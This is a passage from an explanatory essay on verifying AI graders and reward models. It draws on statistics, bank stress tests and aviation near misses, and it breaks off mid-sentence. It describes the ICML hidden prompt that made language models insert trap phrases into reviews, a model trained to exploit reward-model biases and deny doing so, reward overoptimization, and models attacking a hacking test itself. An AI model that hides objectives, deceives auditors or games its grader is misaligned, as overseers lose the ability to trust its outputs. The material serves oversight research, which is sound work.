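Detecting a change takes more work than finding one example. Suppose the share of wrong approvals rises from 10 to 15 per cent. The organisation wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. It needs to re-check about 700 approvals in each period by the rule of thumb used earlier for medical complications, or 686 by a more exact formula. At ten minutes each, that takes about 114 hours, or roughly three weeks of one person's time, which is practical every few months but not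 at every checkpoint of a fast training run.

To detect the same rise in the false approval rate, the organisation needs all 686 outputs to be bad ones. In the earlier example 26 per cent of outputs were bad, so a reviewer would have to read about 2,640 to find that many. Large changes can be detected with far fewer outputs. About 110 bad outputs before training and 110 after would be enough to notice a jump like the one among Wen and colleagues' programming raters, from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent.

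Rare kinds of question need their own samples. Former capitals made up 17 of the 750 questions Yue and Vance used to train their models, so a random sample of 299 would contain about seven of them, and a reviewer could easily attribute a few odd verdicts to chance. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate will raise one in every 20 checkpoints on average, so it makes sense to confirm an alarm with a fresh sample before stopping a training run.

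### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Even careful reviewers miss things, and two of them working separately can estimate how much. Suppose both read the same batch of approved outputs. One finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 30 errors are on both lists. The first reviewer found 30 of the second's 50, or 60 per cent. If she finds 60 per cent of all errors, her 60 imply about 100 in total:

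$$N \approx \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

Together the reviewers found 80 different errors, so about 20 remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark some fish, then count how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

The estimate assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier than the rest for the other to find. Suppose the batch contains another 60 errors that neither can recognise, such as convincing citations of guidelines that don't exist. The true total is then 160, but the two lists don't change, so the estimate is still 100.

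This can badly mislead accurate reviewers. Imagine 1,000 bad outputs and two model graders that each miss 80 of them. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same output about 6 times. If they shared misses 7.7 times as often, as the leading models did in Hossain and colleagues' study, both would miss about 49. Together they would find 951, 889 of them found by both, and the formula would estimate a total of 952. The organisation would conclude that the graders had missed one bad output, when they had missed 49.

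The estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum when the reviewers have similar training. But if a chemist and a lawyer each look mainly for errors in their own field, their lists will hardly overlap and the formula will give too high a total. Two reviewers with different methods, such as a pharmacist with a dosing manual and a program that looks up every citation, are still the better choice because they are less likely to miss the same errors.

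### Planted items

A planted item is a test case mixed unmarked into an evaluator's ordinary work. The organiser already knows the right answer, so can measure the evaluator without a second reviewer. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), a study of grammar, three people judged 720 pairs of sentences, and each answered all 12 planted items correctly. This is good evidence that they were paying attention but weaker evidence of skill, since a rater who gets such items wrong one time in five would still get all 12 right about 7 per cent of the time.

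The best planted items are real outputs that fooled an evaluator until a re-check exposed them. Errors made by damaging good answers, for instance by changing a dose, may be easier to spot than those a model has learned to make. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. The method did little better than guessing on their own model, whose faults had arisen through ordinary training.

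These items go out of date. Raters remember the striking ones and may discuss them with colleagues, and the model starts making different mistakes. An organisation that regularly re-checks outputs finds replacements and can retire each item after a few uses. Deliberately training a model hard against the grader can produce more.

Keeping planted items secret depends mostly on small precautions. A planted item should have the same length and format as the others and arrive at the usual times. Team leaders whose bonuses depend on the results should not know which items are planted. The organiser has to remove the items before the ratings go into training, and keep the answers out of any text a future grader might learn from. Raters can know that planted items exist, just as the auditors in Gujarat knew the odds of a back-check. If a grader does much better on planted items than on re-checked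 ordinary outputs, it may be able to tell them apart.

A hidden marker can also show whether an evaluator did the work at all. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, describe using one on their reviewers that year. Some reviewers had agreed not to use language models. The organisers added an instruction to every submitted paper that people would not see but a language model would read, telling it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion.

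The phrases turned up in 795 reviews by 506 people who had promised not to use a model. A person checked every case, and the organisers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers, who had been reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work.

The 795 reviews were about 1 per cent of the total, but the true share of rule-breakers was certainly higher. Many reviewers were allowed to use a model and so could not break the rule. The trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, and anyone who knew about it could delete the instruction or rewrite the review. Models also sometimes ignored the instruction, though in tests most followed it more than 80 per cent of the time. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026)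 quotes a critic, Atito, who calls hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that does not address the larger problems of peer review. The criticism is fair, because the phrases prove only that a reviewer broke a promise, not that the review was bad. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, calls the method "viable and feasible".

Developers who pay for human ratings have the same problem. While training their raters, Wen and colleagues dismissed some whose evaluations read like ChatGPT's, and they disabled copying so that the rest could not paste programs into it. When a rater has a language model do the work, the developer is relying on a model grader without knowing it. If that model belongs to the same family as the one in training, the ratings will also be biased toward that family's outputs. Hidden phrases in the rating page would catch raters who use a model carelessly, provided that the raters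 had agreed to a rule against it and a person confirmed each finding.

### When no better judge exists

The procedure assumes that somebody can judge an output better than the first evaluator did. For a new mathematical argument or a long-term business plan, there may be no such person. A second language model does not solve the problem. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a grader is no more capable than the model it grades, correcting for the grader's bias can at most halve the number of true answers needed. An organisation that would otherwise need 686 true answers would still need at least 343.

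The objection applies to less of today's training than it seems to. Wen and colleagues' raters were often wrong after three minutes, but readers without a time limit had settled the same questions. Much human feedback comes from people in a hurry, who would judge better if they simply had more time. For tasks where more time would not be enough, the objection has three partial answers.

One approach is to check the tasks that can be checked. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy collapsed late in training while its reward kept rising. Supplying the true answer for 10 per cent of the prompts, or even 1 per cent, prevented the collapse. Milikic and colleagues used Lean's verdicts on the proofs it had checked by the time their model grader finished, and the grader's predictions for the rest. The resulting model proved 62.2 per cent of test problems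 at the first attempt, compared with 62.4 per cent when Lean did all the checking. But a model may learn to be careful only on the kinds of task that somebody checks. Yue and Vance's results make this a real concern, because their models learned different habits for former and present-day capitals.

Another way to check a grader's scores is to wait for the outcome. A building inspector eventually passes or fails the wall, a forecast comes true or doesn't, and a program may break in its first busy month. A developer that has kept the grader's scores can compare them with these results. The comparison comes too late for the model trained on those scores, but it shows which of the grader's verdicts to distrust next time. Records of outcomes are incomplete, however, because people who never discover that they got bad advice don't report it.

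The most expensive method is to have experts examine a few cases thoroughly. If they find nothing wrong in 59 randomly chosen outputs, the fault rate is probably below 5 per cent, though rarer faults could still exist. Reviewing those outputs takes about twelve working weeks at one expert-day per case. Ansari and colleagues had collected 13,760 verdicts from models before their doctors finished reviewing. Experts can also examine cases on which graders disagree, where they are likely to find more errors, but those cases must be excluded from the calculated rate because they are not typical. If a developer can't do any of this for a type of task, it should record the false approval rate for that type as unknown, however well its graders agree.

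## Stress-testing banks and evaluators

Re-checking a grader's verdicts shows how well it judges the outputs it sees today. A developer about to train a model harder also needs to know how well the grader will judge the outputs that training will produce. Bank supervisors have a similar problem, because a bank that looks sound in a good year may fail in a bad one. They use stress tests to estimate whether a bank would survive conditions worse than today's.

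### How a bank stress test works

Suppose a bank has lent $100 billion and has $10 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. To test the bank, the supervisor first writes a scenario, a severe recession described in numbers. In the US central bank's latest test (Federal Reserve, 2026), unemployment rises to 10 per cent, house prices fall by 30 per cent and share prices by 58 per cent.

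A loss model, which statisticians fit to the records of past borrowers, then turns the scenario into a loss rate for each kind of loan. For the imaginary bank it might give these figures:

| Kind of loan | Amount lent | Loss rate in the scenario | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $50 billion | 3% | $1.5 billion |
| Business loans | $30 billion | 8% | $2.4 billion |
| Credit cards | $20 billion | 18% | $3.6 billion |
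| Total | $100 billion | | $7.5 billion |

The bank also earns $3.5 billion during the recession, so its capital ratio afterwards, ignoring tax and any change in lending, is

$$\frac{10 + 3.5 - 7.5}{100} = 6\%$$

Real tests give safer assets less weight in the denominator of this fraction. The American minimum for the main capital ratio is 4.5 per cent, so the bank passes. But the result depends heavily on the loss model. If business loans really lose 16 per cent in such a recession, the ratio falls to 3.6 per cent, which is too low to pass.

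The Federal Reserve also uses the result to decide how much capital a bank must hold in normal times. The imaginary bank's ratio fell by 4 points, so it would have to keep about 4 points of capital above the minimum, plus an allowance for dividends. Capital is expensive for a bank's owners, so they care a great deal about the details of the loss model.

### Why the 2009 test calmed investors

In early 2009 investors could not tell which American banks were close to failure, so they distrusted all of them. Michael Barr, now a Federal Reserve governor, was at the Treasury at the time and describes the first stress test as an ad hoc measure to restore confidence (*Preserving the dynamism and credibility of stress testing*, 2025).

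The authorities tested the 19 largest banking groups. They modelled the losses on each category of loan, applied the models to each bank's holdings, and calculated how much capital the bank needed to keep lending (Federal Reserve, 2025). They then published the scenario, the basic method and the result for every bank. Ten of the 19 needed more capital, about $75 billion in total.

Publishing bad results could have started a panic. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) considers it critical that the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that fell short and could not raise the money privately. Investors could believe good results because this promise left supervisors free to report that a bank was weak. A supervisor without such a promise has a reason to pass a weak bank, since failing it might cause it to collapse. The promise also makes it hard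 to tell how much of the recovery in confidence came from the published results and how much from the promised capital.

### What the failed tests left out

An earlier American stress test, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had failed. The two companies buy or guarantee a large part of the country's home loans. Congress ordered the test in 1992, and their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), took almost ten years to develop it. When it came into force in 2002, three economists concluded in *Fannie Mae Papers* that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero". By their reported figures, both companies comfortably met it in each of the next 24 quarters. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

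Frame and colleagues rebuilt the part of the test that dealt with 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, the source of most of the losses. OFHEO had fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it, although lending practices changed. During the crisis, defaults ran at four to five times the predicted rate. The researchers then worked out when different versions of the test would have shown too little capital against these mortgages:

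| Version of the test | First warning |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's model and scenario | Third quarter of 2008, when the companies failed |
| Same model, refitted every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Refitted, with extra variables such as credit scores and unemployment | Second quarter of 2007 |
| As above, with the fall in house prices that really happened | Third quarter of 2006 |

In OFHEO's scenario, house prices fell by 11 per cent, while in reality they fell by 18 per cent. Frame and colleagues do not blame OFHEO much for the gap, since hardly anyone expected such a fall, and a test strict enough that no company passing it could ever collapse would require an enormous amount of capital. They criticise OFHEO for letting prices rise during the first ten quarters of the scenario, when new mortgages are increasingly likely to default.

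Even the best version in the table gave no warning until the housing market was turning. The test covered only loans already on the books, and more than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO against including future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative. They were right that it would be, but leaving those loans out amounted to assuming there would be none.

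Developers can easily make the same two mistakes when they test an AI grader. One is to keep testing it on bad answers collected before training, which freezes the developer's model of what bad answers look like. The other is to test it only on the current model's answers, which leaves out the answers that the next round of training will produce, the equivalent of new business.

In July 2011 the French-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European Banking Authority stress test with a capital ratio of 10.4 per cent after simulated losses, more than twice the pass mark of 5 per cent. By October Belgium, France and Luxembourg were rescuing it. Dexia financed long-term loans with short-term borrowing and held a lot of southern European government debt, but the test's scenario did not include a default by a European government. The test also measured whether banks had enough capital, so a good result was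 little evidence that a bank could keep borrowing, and Dexia's immediate trouble was that other institutions stopped lending to it.

Silicon Valley Bank, which the 2018 rollback had spared from yearly testing, failed before its first Federal Reserve test, due in 2024. An earlier test might not have helped, because the scenarios of the time mostly assumed that interest rates would fall or stay low. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when rates rise. If a bank holds $100 billion of bonds that lose about 6 per cent of their value for every percentage point that rates rise, a 3-point rise costs it roughly $18 billion. A test that assumed a 2-point fall would show a gain of about $12 billion on the same bonds and miss the bank's largest risk.

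The main scenarios for 2025 and 2026 also have falling interest rates. The Federal Reserve explains that banks' capital was lower in 2026 partly because rates fell less than in the previous scenario, which left smaller gains on bonds. Falling rates are realistic in a recession, so the choice is defensible for a single scenario. But it means that adding a second scenario with rising rates would be more useful than making the first one harsher.

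### Whether to publish the test

Banks want to see the models that determine their capital requirements. If the models stay secret, a bank that finds an error cannot prove it, outside experts cannot suggest improvements, and a supervisor who wanted to go easy on the industry could weaken the models without anyone noticing. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued in regreport.info's *Fed opens stress tests to public comment* (2025) against setting capital requirements in a way "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny".

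The case against publication is that banks will fit their business to the model, a form of capture by optimization in which a loss model takes the place of a grader. Suppose the published model expects every business loan to lose 8 per cent in a recession, when loans to dentists would really lose 4 per cent and loans to restaurants 12 per cent. Restaurants pay 2 percentage points more interest. A bank that moves $10 billion from dentists to restaurants earns an extra $200 million a year. Its losses on those loans in the test stay at $800 million, and the extra interest slightly improves its result. Its real losses on them in a recession would rise from $400 million to $1.2 billion. This can happen without anyone at the bank intending to cheat, because staff may simply notice that lending to restaurants is more profitable for the same amount of capital.

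Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warned of such gaming and of an "ossified exercise" that would give "illusory comfort". OFHEO's history supports the warning about ossification. The law required its test to be specific enough for anyone with the data to reproduce, and OFHEO published every equation and parameter. Any change to them then required another round of public comment, clearance by other agencies and republication. Frame and colleagues think this turned the test into a compliance exercise and gave OFHEO less reason to keep improving it.

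Besides having published its model, OFHEO had the handicap of depending on Congress for its budget every year, and the companies it supervised spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After it investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, a provision in its initial 2005 budget would have withheld the money until its director was replaced. A regulator in that position might have left its model unchanged even if the model had been secret. But because OFHEO had published the model, Frame and colleagues could rebuild it and show what had gone wrong.

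The Federal Reserve had tried to satisfy both sides in 2019 by disclosing more about its models, but not enough for banks to reverse-engineer the test. That compromise ended in December 2024, when the Federal Reserve announced in *Due to evolving legal landscape* (2024) that it would seek public comment on major changes. Banking groups sued soon afterwards to gain a say over the scenarios, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. In an October 2025 memo, Federal Reserve staff (2025) proposed publishing each model's equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, along with the alternatives that staff had considered.

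While the public commented on the models, the Federal Reserve left them largely unchanged for the 2026 test, and in February it froze banks' capital buffers until 2027. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, calling this the stagnation he had predicted and objecting that the few changes to the models made the test milder. All 32 banks passed in June. Their combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 points in the test, from 12.8 to 11.2 per cent, a smaller fall than in recent years. The Federal Reserve attributes part of the improvement to higher projected interest income after a profitable 2025. As with the audit inspectors' results, the headline figure would improve whether the banks performed better or the test became easier.

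Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026 by 6 votes to 1. The Fed will now invite public comment every year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. 吳 (2026) reported in *聯準會拍板銀行壓力測試改革 資本要求穩定性增五成* that the revised models will first apply to the 2027 test, and that banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks a year, with the more damaging one counting. The public was to have 60 days to comment on a further change, to the model of banks' fee income.

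From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's last two results when it sets the buffer. It expects the whole package to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. Averaging alone can nearly do this, as a little algebra shows. If a bank's results in successive years are *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>, the change in its two-year average is

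$$\frac{x_2 + x_3}{2} - \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} = \frac{x_3 - x_1}{2}$$

Averaging a bank's stress-test results over two years typically halves their year-to-year change when they vary at random around a stable level. But it also delays warnings. If a bank becomes much riskier and the fall in its capital ratio under the test jumps from 3 percentage points to 7, the average that year is only 5.

The banks' associations welcomed the rules, and Barr cast the only vote against them. 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* reports that Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official, called for supervisors to stop setting capital with an increasingly hollow exercise and use the tests to look for weaknesses instead. Barr had earlier made a similar proposal, which Banking Dive reports would separate the tests from binding capital requirements and raise those requirements, so that supervisors could redesign the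 tests freely.

His proposal is attractive because most of the trouble comes from using one test for two purposes. Deciding how much money a bank may pay its owners requires stable, public rules, but finding unknown weaknesses requires tests that change often and surprise people. An organisation that tests AI evaluators could likewise base its decisions on a published test with a fixed pass mark, and use a changing set of secret tests to learn.

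Secrecy protects an AI grader less than it protects a bank supervisor, though. A bank gets one result a year, while a model in training may receive a thousand scores at every step, and those scores reveal what the grader rewards even if nobody publishes its instructions. Secrecy is useful mainly for tests whose scores never reach the training algorithm or the people who choose between versions of the model. The organisers of these tests can publish retired items and let an independent reviewer examine the current ones in confidence.

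### Finding the point where a rater breaks

An ordinary stress test checks whether a bank would survive a given set of conditions. A reverse stress test starts from the bank's failure and works back to what would cause it. The imaginary bank's capital ratio fell to 6 per cent in the scenario, with losses of $7.5 billion. It would have reached the 4.5 per cent minimum if losses had been $9 billion, just 20 per cent more than the model predicted, and a "pass" alone doesn't show how small that margin is.

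A rater's breaking point is where higher scores stop meaning better outputs. A developer can look for it by selecting outputs more and more strictly by the rater's score while tracking their quality with a better measure. The simplest method is best-of-*n* selection, in which a model writes *n* answers to the same question and the developer keeps the one the rater scores highest. A larger *n* creates more chances for the rater to overrate a bad answer.

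Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Judging enough answers by hand would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model stand in for the true judge. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, which played the part of imperfect raters, and selected answers by the small models' scores with *n* as high as 60,000. The small models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose, levelled off and in many cases fell. This formula fitted the large model's score well:

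$$\text{true score} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from those of the starting model, whose true score the researchers set to zero. It is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the selected answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made each one. For best-of-*n* the divergence is simple to calculate:

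$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here *a* is the initial gain per unit of *d*, when the rater is still a good guide, and *b* is how quickly the rater's mistakes reduce that gain. The slope of the curve is *a* − 2*bd*, so the true score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at *d* = *a*/*b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the score peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and is back to zero at *d* = 10. Beyond that, selection by the rater gives worse answers than no selection.

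In practice, *d* grows very slowly with *n*. Reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion answers to each question, so no developer would break this rater by best-of-*n* selection. A rater with *b* = 0.25 breaks much sooner:

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | True score if *b* = 0.1 | True score if *b* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
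| 10,000 | 2.87 | 2.04 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 0.66 |

The two raters look rather similar when there are only one or 16 answers to choose from. A developer can tell them apart by dividing each true score by its *d*. According to the formula, the result is *a* − *bd*, a straight line, so two or three measurements at modest *n* are enough to estimate *a* and *b* and predict the peak. However, a small measurement error can change the prediction considerably. If the first rater's true scores are 0.9 at *d* = 1 and 1.6 at *d* = 2, the line puts the peak at *d* = 5. If an error turns 1.6 into 1.5, the predicted peak moves to 3.5. It is safer to use the formula to decide where to look, and to measure as close to the suspected peak as the budget allows.

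Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, withstood more optimization. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were of little use. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, followed a slightly different curve, *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), and moved the model much further from its starting point for a similar gain. So a value of *d* that is safe for best-of-*n* can't serve as a limit for training. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, but in these experiments the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not produce better answers at a given distance.

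The true judge in this study was a model, so the exact curve may not hold for people, but the same rise and fall has also appeared with human judges. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues optimised summaries more and more strongly against a reward model and asked people to compare the results. People preferred the summaries at first, then liked them less and less as the reward model's score kept rising.

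Later researchers have tried to delay or prevent the decline. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, gave each answer the lowest of several reward models' scores, so that a bad answer scored well only if every model overrated it. This almost eliminated the decline under best-of-*n* selection. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that such groups reduce the problem without removing it, because their members share some mistakes, much like the panels of graders in the previous section. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar declines with methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

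A developer could run such a test on a model grader before training. Suppose it takes 200 questions and has the current model write 1,000 answers to each. The grader scores every answer, and for each question the developer selects the highest-scoring answer from groups of 1, 4, 16, 64, 250 and 1,000. A better judge then scores the selected answers, at most 1,200 in total, without knowing which group each came from. At ten minutes each, this takes up to 200 hours, or about five weeks for one person. If the judge's scores stop rising at 64 answers while the grader's scores keep rising, the developer has found the breaking point, and the answers selected from the larger groups show what kinds of answers the grader overrates. The false approval rate among those answers would be a useful second measure.

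Human raters could not score 200,000 answers. The developer can instead train a reward model on a sample of the raters' choices, use it to select the highest-scoring answers, and ask the raters to judge only those. This would show whether the selected answers mislead the raters themselves, as happened to Wen and colleagues' raters after the model was trained, or only the reward model.

Selection has the same blind spot as OFHEO's test because it covers only answers that the current model already writes occasionally. A trick that turns up once in 100,000 answers would appear about twice among the 200,000, too rarely to affect the averages, but long training could still make it common. So it is also worth training a spare copy of the model against the grader for much longer than planned, while the better judge re-checks samples. If the developer plans to stop at step 100 and quality peaks at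 step 400, the margin is comfortable, but if it peaks at step 120, quality could start falling before step 100 in a slightly different run.

### A drill with a known answer

Stress tests can also examine the people who are supposed to detect trouble. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked other researchers to find out what was wrong with it. Because Marks and his colleagues already knew the answer, they could see who found it.

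The hidden objective was to please reward models, even when users would not want the result. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to deny any such aim when questioned. The model also exploited the biases left out of this second step, which suggests that it had learned the general objective.

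Four teams searched for worrying behaviour and its cause without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained. Three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, prompted the model to behave in revealing ways, and used a technique that breaks the model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not find the objective.

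Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate between about 20 and 99 per cent, and the fourth team may have been unlucky. But its failure is consistent with how much the training data helped the others, and outside testers often have no more access than that team had. The exercise was also easier than real work because the teams were looking for something worrying in a model that certainly contained it. An ordinary evaluator must also recognise when there is nothing to find, so a fuller drill would include some unmodified models and count false alarms.

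Anthropic later used the same model to test automated auditors. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), a single AI agent working under realistic conditions identified the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the figure rose to 42 per cent. These figures no longer reflect what AI agents can do, but they show how organisations can compare auditing methods when the answer is known, which is hardly possible with real cases.

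A developer could run the drill on its own checks. Someone outside the team that re-checks graders would give the team ten to examine, including five trained to reward a particular flaw, such as citations that nobody can find. The team would not know how many were faulty. If it caught four of the five and wrongly flagged one of the others, the developer would have a rough estimate of how often the team misses faulty graders and how often it flags sound ones. Like planted items, the planted flaws should come from real training runs where possible.

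### Scenarios nobody imagined

A stress test can include only scenarios that someone has thought of. European supervisors could imagine a government default in 2011 but chose to leave it out. More often, designers omit a scenario because it hasn't occurred to them. The designers of OpenAI's hacking test had prepared for models that were good or bad at the exercise, but the models that broke into Hugging Face attacked the exercise itself.

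Reverse stress tests depend less on imagination, because the training algorithm searches for weaknesses and may find one that nobody had thought of. They still depend on the better measure. If the expert who judges the selected answers believes a false claim that the grader rewards, quality will seem to keep rising and the test will find no breaking point. A second measure of a different kind makes this less likely.

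Near misses, especially those at other organisations, are a good source of new test scenarios. If one developer reports that its grader has begun to accept invented dosing guidelines, every other developer can quickly test its own grader for the same fault. People who did not build the grader can also suggest ways to fool it, preferably before they see the existing tests, because a list of known dangers tends to limit what people think of next.

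Banks prepare for the surprises that remain by holding more capital than any single scenario requires. A developer can do the equivalent by stopping training well before the measured breaking point. The right size for that margin is partly guesswork. OFHEO's predictions of default were wrong by a factor of four or five, even after years of work on a kind of loan with decades of records, and the records on AI graders are much shorter.

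## Making sure a warning leads to a decision

A developer that has found its grader's breaking point still has to stop training before reaching it. Somebody must report the measurement to a person who is able and willing to halt the training. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. Pilots, controllers and automatic systems had recorded close calls there for years, but nobody with the authority to reroute the helicopters had done so.

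### The warnings before the Washington collision

The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac River that ran beneath the approach to runway 33. Helicopters were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet there. At that height, a helicopter over the eastern shore had only about 75 feet of clearance from a landing aircraft, and less if it strayed towards the middle of the river. Controllers mostly relied on helicopter pilots to see the airliners and keep away from them, even at night.

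The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates such accidents, found that the danger had shown up in many places. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, described them to Congress:

| Warning | What it showed | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary reports by airline pilots, February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters | The airline and the FAA reviewed such reports but did not identify the risk |
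| Automated position data, October 2021 to December 2024 | 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | Hardly anyone monitored the figure |
| Radar data for helicopter Routes 1 and 4 | 5.6 encounters a month within 500 feet | The FAA had not used the data for this purpose |
| Automated alerts, June 2022 to May 2025 | 874 potentially risky events | Reviewers classed none as a near collision |
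| Proposals by the airport's controllers, from 2013 | Route 4 ran too close to landing aircraft | The FAA did not adopt them |

The pilots' reports came to about 18 a year, while the radar data imply about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet. Even if every report concerned an encounter that close, this reporting programme captured only about a quarter of them. The figure of 390 a month is too broad. It adds up to the 15,214 "close-proximity events" that FlightGlobal reported in March 2025, but in many of them the pilots may have seen each other and passed safely. Somebody had to decide which encounters were too close, and the FAA had no standard definition.

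This helps to explain why the reviewers found nothing in 874 alerts. According to Homendy, they mainly considered whether anyone had broken a rule, rather than how likely a collision had been. When a pilot takes responsibility for keeping clear of another aircraft by eye, no rule sets a minimum distance, so a very close pass could be legal. An inspector of AI graders could make the same mistake by checking whether a grader followed its rubric without looking at what it had approved.

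The controllers understood the danger best. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or abolishing that part of Route 4. They made further proposals in later years, and members of the group recalled that senior management never explained the lack of action. The group also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground where aircraft might collide. The FAA removed the disputed section of Route 4 from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the accident.

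NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reported 74 findings and made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. The investigators blamed the design of the route, the reliance on pilots' eyesight, and the FAA and the Army's failure to act on signs of danger. They also described a gradual drift in working habits. Some helicopter pilots had begun to report an airliner in sight before they had found it, because doing so kept traffic moving and nothing bad had happened as a result.

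Several of the remedies concern what happens after someone records a warning. The NTSB wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of these encounters and promptly tell everyone involved in one. Telling those involved takes few resources and seems to work. Helicopter operators had mostly been unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision warnings in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

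### Why people discount near misses

A lucky escape can make people less cautious. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional spacecraft project manager who had made poor decisions, such as skipping a review to save time. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, others that it failed, and a third group that the spacecraft developed a serious fault but survived because it happened to be well aligned with the sun. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission went smoothly, and higher than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

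In another of their experiments, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on when a storm might damage it. Those who knew that earlier drives in such weather had ended safely were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone had the same information about the odds. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses make a danger feel smaller without giving people a reason to think it less likely.

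Relaxing after a lucky escape can be rational. If nobody knows the odds, each safe outcome is some evidence that they are good, but weaker evidence than people tend to think. By the time of the Washington collision, the radar data contained about 350 encounters within 500 feet on the two routes. By the rule of three, 350 encounters without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of nearly 1 per cent per encounter. At 5.6 encounters a month, that would mean a collision about every 21 months.

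In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) looked for the same tendency in real companies. Their statistical model used American airlines' records from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines could not distort the result. Airlines had fewer accidents after their own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but they did not improve after incidents with no clear sign of serious danger. The study is observational, so something else that changed at the same time may explain part of the improvement. Still, its results fit the experiments and suggest that experienced organisations with strong reasons to care about safety have the same weakness.

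The description of an event can counteract this. In experiments on hurricanes and other hazards, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people took more precautions if they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen. A report about a grader should therefore explain how the event would have ended without luck. "An engineer caught a wrong dose before release" sounds like a safeguard at work. "The grader approved a wrong dose, no scheduled check found it, and an engineer noticed it by chance the evening before release" describes the same event and makes the danger plain. The nuclear regulator expresses this kind of danger as a probability of core damage.

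### What a noisy alarm is worth

People also ignore warnings because most alarms are false, even when the alarm is fairly accurate. Suppose 1 per cent of cases are bad, and a monitor detects 90 per cent of these but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the good ones. Out of 10,000 cases, 100 are bad and set off 90 alarms. The 9,900 good cases set off 495. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

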